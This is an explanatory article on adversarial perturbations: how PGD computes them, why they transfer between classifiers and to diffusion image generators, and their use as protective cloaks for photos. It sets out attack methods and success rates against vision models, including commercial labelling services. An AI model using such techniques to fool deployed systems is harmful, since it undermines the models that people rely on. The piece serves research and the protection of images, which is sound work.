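# Adversarial perturbations that transfer across generative models, and what they can protect

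## What an adversarial perturbation is, and how image models read a picture

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model fail. An image classifier, for example, is a model that sorts pictures into categories such as "robin". A change too faint for a person to notice can make it give a confident wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two research groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with independently finding an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks in 2013. Researchers had shown the same weakness in simple spam filters as early as 2004.

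Adversarial perturbations were a computer security topic for years before image generators created a second use for them. Since 2023, artists and people who appear in photographs have been able to add perturbations to their own pictures before posting them, hoping that a generator will then edit the pictures badly or learn the wrong thing from them. Researchers call these protective perturbations, or cloaks. The owner of a picture rarely knows which model a stranger will use, so a cloak computed on one model also has to work on others. This property is called transfer, and it depends on what the models have in common, starting with how each one turns a picture into numbers.

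### The picture as a list, and the budget

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. The numbers run from 0 to 255, and most models divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. If x is this list, a perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and the altered picture is x + δ.

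The budget, ε, is the most that any one colour value may change. A budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. In symbols, |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i, which papers usually write as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and in practice nearly all of them do. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that a budget of 4/255 can be enough to make a classifier put a picture of a robin in a wrong category, even though it had recognised the robin with 98.23% confidence before the change.

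Image files store whole numbers, so a change smaller than 1/255 vanishes when the owner saves the picture. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore round the protected photo to 8 bits per value before releasing it. A budget of 4/255 then leaves nine choices for each value, from four steps below the original to four steps above. Studies of protection tend to use budgets of about this size. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), a study of cloaks against current image editors, compared 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32 out of 255.

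The budget only approximates how visible a change is. A change of 8 steps is easier to spot in a clear sky than in foliage, but the budget applies the same limit to both. It is useful because it is simple to enforce during a search.

### Searching within the budget

With nine choices at each of 786,432 positions, nobody can try every perturbation. The search needs a direction, and the model's own loss supplies one. The loss L is the number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training consists of adjusting the model's weights θ to lower it. Someone looking for a perturbation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it:

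maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this search the inner half of a larger problem, in which a developer chooses weights that keep even the worst-case loss low. An older form of the search, which *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) gives as the general one, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The budgeted form suits protection better because an owner can decide beforehand how much damage to the picture is acceptable.

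The standard method for the budgeted problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from the usual habit of lowering a loss. Here the loss goes up.) It relies on the gradient, a list of 786,432 slopes, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. A single backward pass through the network yields all of them. The procedure runs as follows:

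1. Start from the picture plus a random change that lies inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Discard the size of each slope, keep its sign, and move every value by a fixed small step α in that direction.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, pull the value back to the limit. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and t counting the rounds:

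x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a value that starts unchanged and whose slope stays positive reaches its limit in four rounds and stays there. Only the sign of the slope is kept because the budget limits each value separately, so a value with a gentle slope is worth changing by the full amount, just like one with a steep slope. Repeating the step helps because the slopes change as the picture changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of full size ε.

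Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search gets trapped in poor solutions, as it easily could with so many variables, by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small pictures. The loss levelled off after a few rounds, and the final values were almost the same whatever the starting point. But the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. One picture therefore has many unrelated perturbations that do about equal harm to the model they were made for, and the loss on that model doesn't show which of them would harm another model.

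### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Adding δ to the picture shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. The shift is largest when δ raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every term is then positive, so with n values and weights of average size m, the shift is ε × m × n.

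If every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157, changing one colour value in the 512 by 512 picture shifts the score by a negligible 0.000157. Together, the changes to all 786,432 colour values shift it by about 123.

If the signs are instead chosen by coin toss, the picture changes by exactly as much, but about half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. For n tosses, the difference between the number of heads and tails is typically about √n, so the typical shift is 0.000157 × √786,432, or about 0.14. The aligned change adds all n equal contributions, so its shift is n/√n = √n times as large, here about 887 times. This ratio grows with the size of the picture, even if no single value changes by more.

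The ratio is largest when the weights are all the same size. If they follow a bell curve, it falls to about 0.8√n, which for this picture would still be roughly 700. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a matching result for linear classifiers when the change is measured by its total length. To have the same effect, random noise has to be longer than the worst-case change by a factor that grows as √n.

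The argument applies to neural networks, which are not linear, only so far as they behave nearly linearly over small distances. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, because designers choose components that are easy to train, and those are mostly linear. Their evidence was that the one-step method, which treats the network as a linear function, works. On small pictures of handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. The budget was a quarter of the full scale, a change that would be easy to see in a photograph, though the digits stayed legible. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on altered digits to see which kind of alteration taught resistance. Training on adversarial perturbations cut the error rate to 17.9%, but training on random changes of plus or minus ε left it at 86.2%, as one would expect if random changes almost never point in a harmful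 direction.

### From pixels to latents and back

A classifier turns a picture into a few scores, while a generator produces a picture. Most current generators use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from noisy pictures and then generates a new picture by starting from pure noise. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) saved computation by running this process on a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels. Their latent diffusion model underlies Stable Diffusion, the freely downloadable generator on which researchers have tested most protections.

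The first part is the encoder, a network that compresses the picture x into a shorter list z, the latent. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. In *oboro* (2025), which describes a text-to-image model, a picture of 512 × 512 × 3 values becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4, which has 48 times fewer values. Each position in the latent corresponds roughly to an 8 by 8 patch of the picture, so four numbers replace 192. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 keep sixteen numbers per position, so their latents have 12 times fewer values than the picture.

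During training, the program then mixes noise into the latent. At noise level t the result is

z(t) = √a(t) · z + √(1 − a(t)) · noise

where a(t) falls from nearly 1, almost no noise, to nearly 0, almost nothing else. The third part, the denoiser, receives z(t) and t and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that went in. Older denoisers are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the latent and enlarge it again, and newer ones are transformers, the architecture behind language models. FLUX differs in one respect, as *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) explains: its network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move from noise towards a clean latent. The rest of the arrangement is the same.

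The denoiser also uses the text prompt, which a separate network first turns into a list of vectors. In Rombach and colleagues' design, a mechanism called cross-attention lets each position in the latent draw on the words most relevant to it. To generate a picture, the program starts with random noise in place of z, and the denoiser predicts and removes some of the noise at each of a series of steps. Finally, a decoder trained together with the encoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

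A perturbation can target the encoder, so that x + δ yields a latent far from the true one, or it can target the whole chain and raise the denoiser's prediction error. Both use the same PGD update as before. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) write the second objective as the denoiser's ordinary training loss, averaged over noise levels and random noise, which the search maximises. In either case the perturbation reaches the denoiser only through the encoder, and Stable Diffusion's encoder is a weak point. Developers train an encoder so that the decoder can restore the picture, and *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) lists the terms in that training for Stable Diffusion: pixel error, perceptual similarity and a weak penalty that pulls the latents towards a standard distribution. None of these terms directly rewards mapping two nearly identical pictures to nearly identical latents.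 Rombach and colleagues also pointed out that developers can train an encoder once and reuse it for many generators, so models with different denoisers may share an encoder. A pixel-space diffusion model removes noise directly from the pixels and has no encoder to attack.

### Editing, fine-tuning and training from scratch

People can put someone else's picture to use in three ways, and each asks something different of a perturbation.

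Editing uses an already trained model whose weights stay fixed. In SDEdit, a common method summarised in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), the program adds some noise to the picture and then denoises it under a new prompt. Other editors pass the picture to the denoiser as a reference alongside the text. The perturbation has to disrupt the edit as it happens. The picture's owner does not know the editing instruction in advance, but can compute the perturbation on the editing model itself if its weights are public.

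Fine-tuning, or personalisation, means training a finished model further on a few pictures. DreamBooth, the best-known method, ties a person, an object or a style to a made-up word, which the user can then put into any prompt. The model no longer sees the perturbed picture at that point, so the perturbation works only if it has spoiled what the model learned. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a perturbation fitted to the original weights may become less effective. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of protective methods, describes how Anti-DreamBooth handles this by alternating between updating the perturbation and training the model a little further, so that the perturbation is fitted to the model as it changes.

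If a company trains a model from scratch, the denoiser does not yet exist when the owner posts the picture. The picture will also be one of many millions, so a single cloak can hardly affect the model. Perturbations across many pictures must together teach the model a false association. NIST classes this as data poisoning, an attack at the training stage, whereas a perturbation against a finished model is an evasion attack.

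Image editors can now do some of what once required fine-tuning. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) still distinguished editing from fine-tuning, which gave better results but demanded more computing power and skill. The editors that Grebe and colleagues tested a year later can place a person from a single photo in a new scene without fine-tuning, so a cloak that only disrupts learning does not protect against that use.

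### Surrogates, targets and access

The surrogate is the model used to compute a perturbation, and the target is the model that later receives the picture. If they are the same model, the setting is white-box, and the target's weights are available for computing the gradients that guide the search. In a black-box setting, those weights are unavailable. Some black-box methods send the target thousands of trial pictures and use its outputs to guide the search, but a picture's owner who doesn't know which model to expect can't query it and has to rely on a perturbation transferring from a surrogate.

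Intermediate cases are common. Guo, Lin and colleagues assume that the picture's owner has only the encoder of the editor's model family, since the encoders of open editors are public. They call this grey-box access. The security vocabulary can mislead, because in protection the owner of the picture carries out the "attack" and the person misusing the picture operates the model under attack.

A perturbation can affect a target model even when it is far from the best one for that target. In the linear example, suppose the target's weights are also all of size 0.01 but agree in sign with the surrogate's at only 51% of positions, where chance would give 50%. The perturbation computed on the surrogate then shifts the target's score by about 2.5, which is a fiftieth of its effect on the surrogate but 18 times the typical effect of random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related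 result for searches confined to a random subset of directions. For a linear classifier, the best change within a random 1% of the dimensions needs to be only about ten times longer than the best change overall to have the same effect. Real classifiers trained separately do agree by more than chance.

A perturbation can be designed to cause any wrong output (untargeted) or a particular one, such as a chosen category (targeted). Yuan and colleagues note that the untargeted kind is easier because more outcomes count as success. The distinction is a little different for generators, where the target can be an image. PhotoGuard, an early protection against editing, is targeted, and its encoder version pushes the latent towards that of a chosen image. AdvDM, from the same year, is untargeted and raises the denoising error.

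### Measuring the harm

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two pictures value by value on a logarithmic scale in decibels, and a higher figure means a closer match. If every value changes by the full budget of 4/255, PSNR is 36.1 decibels, and each doubling of the budget lowers it by another 6. On the FLUX.2 editor, Grebe and colleagues' cloaks at 4/255 had a PSNR between 36.7 and 36.9 decibels, so almost all values changed by nearly the full budget.

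LPIPS compares two pictures using the internal features of a trained network. This matches human judgement better than comparing raw pixels does, and a score of 0 means no difference. FID compares two sets of pictures using the statistics of such features, and a lower score means the sets are more alike.

Edit success rate is the share of edits that follow the instruction and still look usable. In Grebe and colleagues' study, a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged each edit, and people rated edits as a check. The rate depends on the judge. On one set of 300 unprotected pictures, Gemini counted 79% of FLUX.2's edits as successes, while the human raters counted 67%.

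*SPIN* (2026), a protection method, uses PSNR and LPIPS to make two comparisons. The first is between the original picture and the protected one, where high PSNR and low LPIPS are good because the owner wants the cloak to be invisible. The second is between the edits of those two pictures, where low PSNR and high LPIPS indicate that the cloak disrupted the edit. Both edits must use the same instruction and random noise, because otherwise they would differ even without the cloak.

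Even then, an edit that comes out differently may still follow the prompt. Tang and colleagues edited photographs with and without PhotoGuard's perturbation and scored how well each result matched its prompt. For prompts close to the original caption, the edit of the protected photograph matched at least as well as the other in 54% of cases on one score and 62% on another. They attribute this to diffusion editors replacing noisy regions with new content from the prompt, so that added noise gives the prompt more influence over the result. That would apply to any added noise, including noise that wasn't designed to disrupt the model.

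A fair test therefore needs a second picture altered by random noise of the same size, with a coin toss deciding whether each value moves up or down. The damage from this noise is usually close to zero for a classifier. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that in one type of problem the chance of a random change causing an error shrinks exponentially with the number of values, though it describes other problems in which the chance never falls below a fixed level. For a generator, the damage can be well above zero, since any noise in the input may alter the output. Only damage beyond what random noise causes is evidence that a perturbation exploits a weakness in the target. A study of transfer that doesn't report this comparison may be measuring little more than a generator's ordinary response to a noisy picture.

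## Classifiers trained separately that make the same mistakes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a perturbation that fools one neural network can also fool another trained on the same task from different random starting weights. This contradicted what they called the natural expectation. The two networks end up with different weights, so a perturbation that fools one might exploit an accident of that network's training and leave the other unaffected.

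### The first tests, on handwritten digits

Researchers worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each stored as a 28-by-28 grid of grey values. For each digit, they searched for the smallest change that made a network misread it, then tested the altered digits on other networks.

The first experiment varied the network's design. Perturbations computed on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units made a smaller network, with two layers of 100, misread 20.3% of the digits. Perturbations computed on the smaller network made the larger one misread 6.6%. Random noise larger than these perturbations caused no errors in either network.

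Szegedy and colleagues then split the 60,000 training pictures into two halves with no picture in common. When two networks had the same design but were trained on different halves, perturbations made for one caused the other to misread 5.9% or 8.2% of the test digits, depending on which network the perturbations came from. Random noise of the same size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly more than on unaltered digits. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 6% to 10% of the full scale on average, the error rates rose to 43% and 27%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. Sharing training pictures mattered more than sharing a design in this experiment, since two networks with different designs but the same half of the data misread 96% and 98% of the digits altered with each other's enlarged perturbations.

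Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, asked whether the two models had to be neural networks. They compared a neural network and four other kinds of learning algorithm on the same digits. Logistic regression and the support vector machine they used are both linear models, but they place the boundary between categories differently. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. The nearest-neighbour method learns no weights and gives a new picture the label of the most similar training pictures.

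Five models of each kind were trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Perturbations from one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. Perturbations also transferred between different kinds of model. Those from logistic regression made the support vector machine misread 91% of digits and the decision tree 87%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on the surrogate. Most of these perturbations used a budget of a quarter of the full scale, which is far too large for a cloak on a photograph. Those computed on the decision tree were only about a tenth as large on average, so their low success rates are not comparable with the rest.

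Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each one 800 queries, trained a logistic regression surrogate on the outputs, and used it to craft images that Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

### Photographs, and the difficulty of choosing the mistake

Recognizing digits is an easy task with ten possible answers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used ImageNet instead, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took five well-known networks (three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For a targeted attack, they picked a wrong label very different in meaning from the correct one and counted a success only if the target model gave that label.

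| Surrogates | Aim | Average change, out of 255 | Success on a model outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any wrong label | about 23 | 61–95% |
| One | A chosen wrong label | about 23 | 0–4% |
| Four | Any wrong label | about 17 | 94–100% |
| Four | A chosen wrong label | about 30 | 11–46% |

(The average is the root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight.)

Untargeted perturbations made with one surrogate usually transferred, but targeted ones almost never did. Liu and colleagues attacked four surrogates at once by searching for a change that raised the average probability the four networks gave to the chosen label. A change that exploits a quirk of one network can raise only that network's probability, so the search tends to favor changes that affect all four. Such changes are also more likely to work on a fifth network. For the first time, a large share of targeted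 perturbations transferred with their chosen labels.

Liu and colleagues also mapped how each network's label changes as a photograph of an anemone fish is altered in two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one. The region in which the networks still labelled the fish correctly had nearly the same outline for all five. Just outside it, along the gradient, all three ResNets labelled the image "orange", but further out the labels differed from network to network. An untargeted perturbation only has to move the image out of the shared region, while a targeted one has to move it into the region for the chosen label. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on its map, so most target labels could not be reached in those two directions.

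The same perturbations affected Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels Liu and colleagues did not know. Of 100 pictures perturbed using VGG-16 alone to receive a chosen label, 57% received labels unrelated to their content, and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. With four surrogate models, the figures were 76% and 18%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye which labels counted as close.

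All these changes were large. A budget of 8/255 can't produce an average change above 8. When Liu and colleagues kept the average below 2, the perturbations still fooled their own surrogate but transferred poorly. The targeted figures also date from 2016 and don't limit what later methods can achieve, including those people have since tried on commercial AI assistants.

### The angle between two gradients

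Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of a perturbation's effect survives the move to another model. Let h be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the picture, and g the gradient of the target's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately

δ · g = δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …

The derivation is simplest if the budget ε limits the total length of δ, written ‖δ‖, instead of each value separately. The change that raises the surrogate's loss most then points along h and has length ε, so δ = ε h/‖h‖. Substituting this gives

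rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (h · g)/‖h‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Someone with access to the target would move along g itself and achieve ε‖g‖. The transferred perturbation therefore does cos θ times the white-box damage.

Suppose a picture has only two values and the models are linear, so that their gradients are their weights. The surrogate has weights (3, 4), and the perturbation can have a length of at most 0.1. The perturbation that most increases the surrogate's loss is (0.06, 0.08), which raises it by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.50. The same perturbation raises the loss of a target with weights (4, 3) by 4 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.48. The largest possible increase for this target is 0.50, so the surrogate's perturbation achieves 96% of it, and 0.96 is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the target's weights are instead (4, −3),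 the largest possible increase is still 0.50, but the surrogate's perturbation raises the loss by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 because the two weight vectors are at right angles.

With a limit on each value, the fraction of the white-box damage that transfers depends on how often the signs of h and g agree, with more weight on positions where g is large. In the earlier example, where the weights were equal, the signs agreed at 51% of positions, which gave 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 of the white-box damage.

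The formula also contains ‖g‖, the steepness of the target's loss, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. Doubling the target's weights from (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles the damage to 0.96, while the transferred share stays at 96%. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. A complicated surrogate has a bumpy loss, and the bumps move when the same kind of model learns from different pictures, so the search for a perturbation can end on a bump that the target doesn't have.

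Demontis and colleagues tested transfer between classifiers of handwritten eights and nines, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 pictures. The cosine between a surrogate's gradients and the target's correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error. Simpler surrogates generally produced perturbations that transferred better, even when the surrogates' training data was cut to a fifth. For data poisoning, however, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target.

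Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of why perturbations transfer between models with different designs and training sets. They proposed that the models are nearly linear, so perturbations line up with a model's weights. Liu and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet fit this explanation less well. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0, yet a single step along one network's gradient fooled the others on 75% to 93% of photographs.

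The two findings are compatible if "close to 0" still means well above chance. The 0.02 in the example with equal weights is small, but it was far more than random noise achieved. A large ε can make up for a small cosine, and Liu and colleagues used large steps. They also found that random noise transferred much worse, so the surrogate's gradient must have carried some information about the other networks. For steps that large, though, the first-order formula is only a rough guide, and where the boundaries between categories lie matters more.

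### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Many directions besides the gradient can fool a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many of these directions can be mutually perpendicular. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the effect of an equally large step along the gradient, at most 1/α² perpendicular directions will work. For example, a model that fails at a fifth of the full effect has up to 25 of them. This limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the squares of the fractions can't add up to more than 1, and 25 × (1/5)² = 1.

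On MNIST digits, which have 784 values, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions of change that fooled a simple network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. So the harmful directions form a connected space with many dimensions, which they call an adversarial subspace, and the two models share much of it. For a pair of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, they found 15 directions, and only about 2 of them transferred.

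Tramèr and colleagues argued that larger subspaces are more likely to overlap. Size alone can't explain the overlap, because two randomly oriented 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space would normally meet only at the origin. The perturbations were also large, with an average change of about 46 out of 255.

They then measured how far a digit has to move before a model classifies it differently. Along the adversarial direction of one neural network, that network's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary lay only 0.32 away from it. When the second network was trained on adversarial perturbations, the gap grew to 0.63, still much less than the perturbations' length of 5. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit, even in random directions and in the direction of a real digit from another class. This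 helps explain why enlarging the perturbations made such a difference for Szegedy and colleagues. The smallest change that fools the surrogate stops just beyond its boundary, often short of the target's, and a moderately larger one crosses both.

### Transfer between newer designs

Since then, vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others, have become common alongside convolutional networks. In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues tested how well perturbations transfer from one design to the other in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. They used five convolutional networks (ResNets), four vision transformers and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One ResNet was the surrogate, and a second network learned to produce a perturbation for each photograph.

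The surrogate misclassified 2,336 of the 9,085 perturbed photographs. The other ResNets also misclassified 82% to 91% of those 2,336, and the transformers 73% to 81%. These shares probably overstate how well the perturbations transfer. The surrogate had trained against the network that produced the perturbations and lost only 18 percentage points of accuracy, less than any of the targets, so the photographs it still got wrong may be hard for any model.

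The loss of accuracy over all 9,085 photographs is a better guide to transfer. It was 39 to 56 percentage points for the other ResNets and 25 to 40 for the transformers. The ResNets also gave the same wrong label as the surrogate more often, in 52% to 63% of shared errors, compared with 43% to 46% for the transformers. The experiment did not compare the perturbations with random noise, so these losses may overstate transfer.

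*STROKE* (2026), which covers small parts of a picture with visible marks, found the same ordering, with moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between those networks and transformers. Transfer was much weaker in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tested models that compare two satellite images and label what has changed on the ground. PGD succeeded 88% of the time on the surrogate but averaged only 4.4% on other models. The highest rate between two different models was 26.6%, for a pair with the same encoder design, and the rate for that pair in the reverse direction was 12.8%.

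Nobody can map all the harmful directions for a large model and check which ones another model shares. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) instead propose that developers testing their own models choose surrogates by comparing how similarly two models represent the same pictures internally. They recommend including both similar and dissimilar surrogates, because each may reveal different weaknesses.

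### When accurate models share no weakness

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task on which transfer fails completely. They started with handwritten threes and sevens and trained two classifiers, one linear and one quadratic, which could also multiply pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

They then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture. The two pixels had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. Neither pixel reveals the digit by itself, so a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixels, gains nothing from the pair. The quadratic model can multiply the two, and the sign of the product identifies the digit. After training on these pictures, both models were still easy to fool, but by different changes. The usual kind of perturbation fooled the linear model, while the quadratic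 model failed when the central pair was changed to match the other digit's pattern. Neither change affected the other model. Fragile models therefore don't necessarily share weaknesses, even if they are accurate on the same task and receive the same pixels.

By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues fooled several models on the unaltered threes and sevens without using a surrogate. They computed the average three and the average seven, then shifted each picture a fixed distance in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. Some pictures showed a faint trace of the wrong digit, but a person could still read them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional one.

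Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this shift must cause errors in the simpler models. The convolutional network did not meet those conditions, and the question is even more open for photographs. The formula for transferred damage takes the angle between two gradients as given, so it doesn't explain why networks with different starting weights, designs and training pictures have gradients that line up better than random directions. One possible explanation is that the networks have all learned to rely on the same features of the data.

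## The experiment that taught a network from adversarial images alone

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested that explanation. They perturbed each training picture so that a network mistook it for something else, then replaced its correct label with the network's wrong one. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged, so the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The researchers concluded that the perturbations consist partly of patterns that people can't see but that occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them. They call these patterns non-robust features.

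### What makes a feature non-robust

A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all pictures. With two categories, the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

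It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst change that the budget allows to each picture:

average of [ the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0.

Features that measure faint patterns fail under perturbation. Suppose f measures how strongly a fixed pattern of length 1 appears in a picture, and the budget limits the length of δ to 0.5. If the pattern's strength has a standard deviation of s among ordinary pictures, scaling the variance to 1 means dividing by s, so the worst perturbation shifts f by 0.5/s. Take two equally useful patterns, each with an average y · f(x) of 0.6. For a conspicuous pattern with s = 2, the shift is 0.25, which leaves an average of 0.35. For a faint one with s = 0.2, the shift is 2.5, which leaves −1.9, so the feature points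 to the wrong category.

Ordinary training doesn't account for this difference, because its loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed pictures with their correct labels, penalises reliance on the faint pattern.

### Random and fixed relabelling

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. For every training picture, they chose a new category and used PGD to find a small change that made the ResNet-50 assign the picture to that category. The change had a total length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 steps out of 255 per colour value. They then added the altered picture to a new training set, labelled with the new category.

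They chose the new categories at random in one set. In the other, they moved every category to the next one on the list, so all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frog". They repeated the experiment on part of ImageNet, grouped into nine kinds of animal, and tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
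| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance is 10% for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because more than half of the underlying categories are breeds of dog.

The fixed set is the more demanding test, even though its accuracy is lower. In that set, the pictures labelled "deer" show cats, and the pictures that show deer are labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible content would label an ordinary deer as a dog and score close to zero, while one that learned from the faint deer patterns PGD had added to the cats would label it as a deer. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so its answers matched the faint patterns more often than the visible content.

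As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. A network trained on those images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, because it had learned the visible content.

### From shared patterns to shared weaknesses

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer follows from this. Training favors any pattern that predicts the label, and the faint patterns are in the data rather than specific to one network. Networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of picture therefore tend to learn many of the same patterns. A perturbation that imitates one of these patterns should fool every network that relies on it. The argument also explains why transfer failed with Tramèr and colleagues' altered threes and sevens, where only the quadratic model could use the pattern in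 the two central pixels.

If this is right, an architecture that learns a lot from the ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed set and measured their accuracy on ordinary pictures. They also trained the same five normally and counted how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that had learned more were also fooled more often, and this held for targeted perturbations too. But five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

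### Other sources of the accuracy

The perturbations may also have contained traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only ten provably robust features. After training on the random set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so part of that set's 63.3% may come from visible features. After training on the fixed set, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance.

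*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because it associates green with frogs, the second network learns the same association from the wrong label, and that association is often correct for real frogs.

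In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this description but disagreed that it undermines their conclusion. They argued that the first network passes features to the second, which can only become accurate if those features are useful on ordinary pictures. Wallace's result does show, however, that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes when adversarial perturbations didn't cause them.

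Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also identified a problem with the definition. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one produces a feature that meets it. The sum predicts the label and is easily changed by small perturbations, but the fragile part contributes nothing to the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition admits such mixtures. They replied that mixtures couldn't have produced the result with fixed labels, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label.

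### Perturbations built not to transfer

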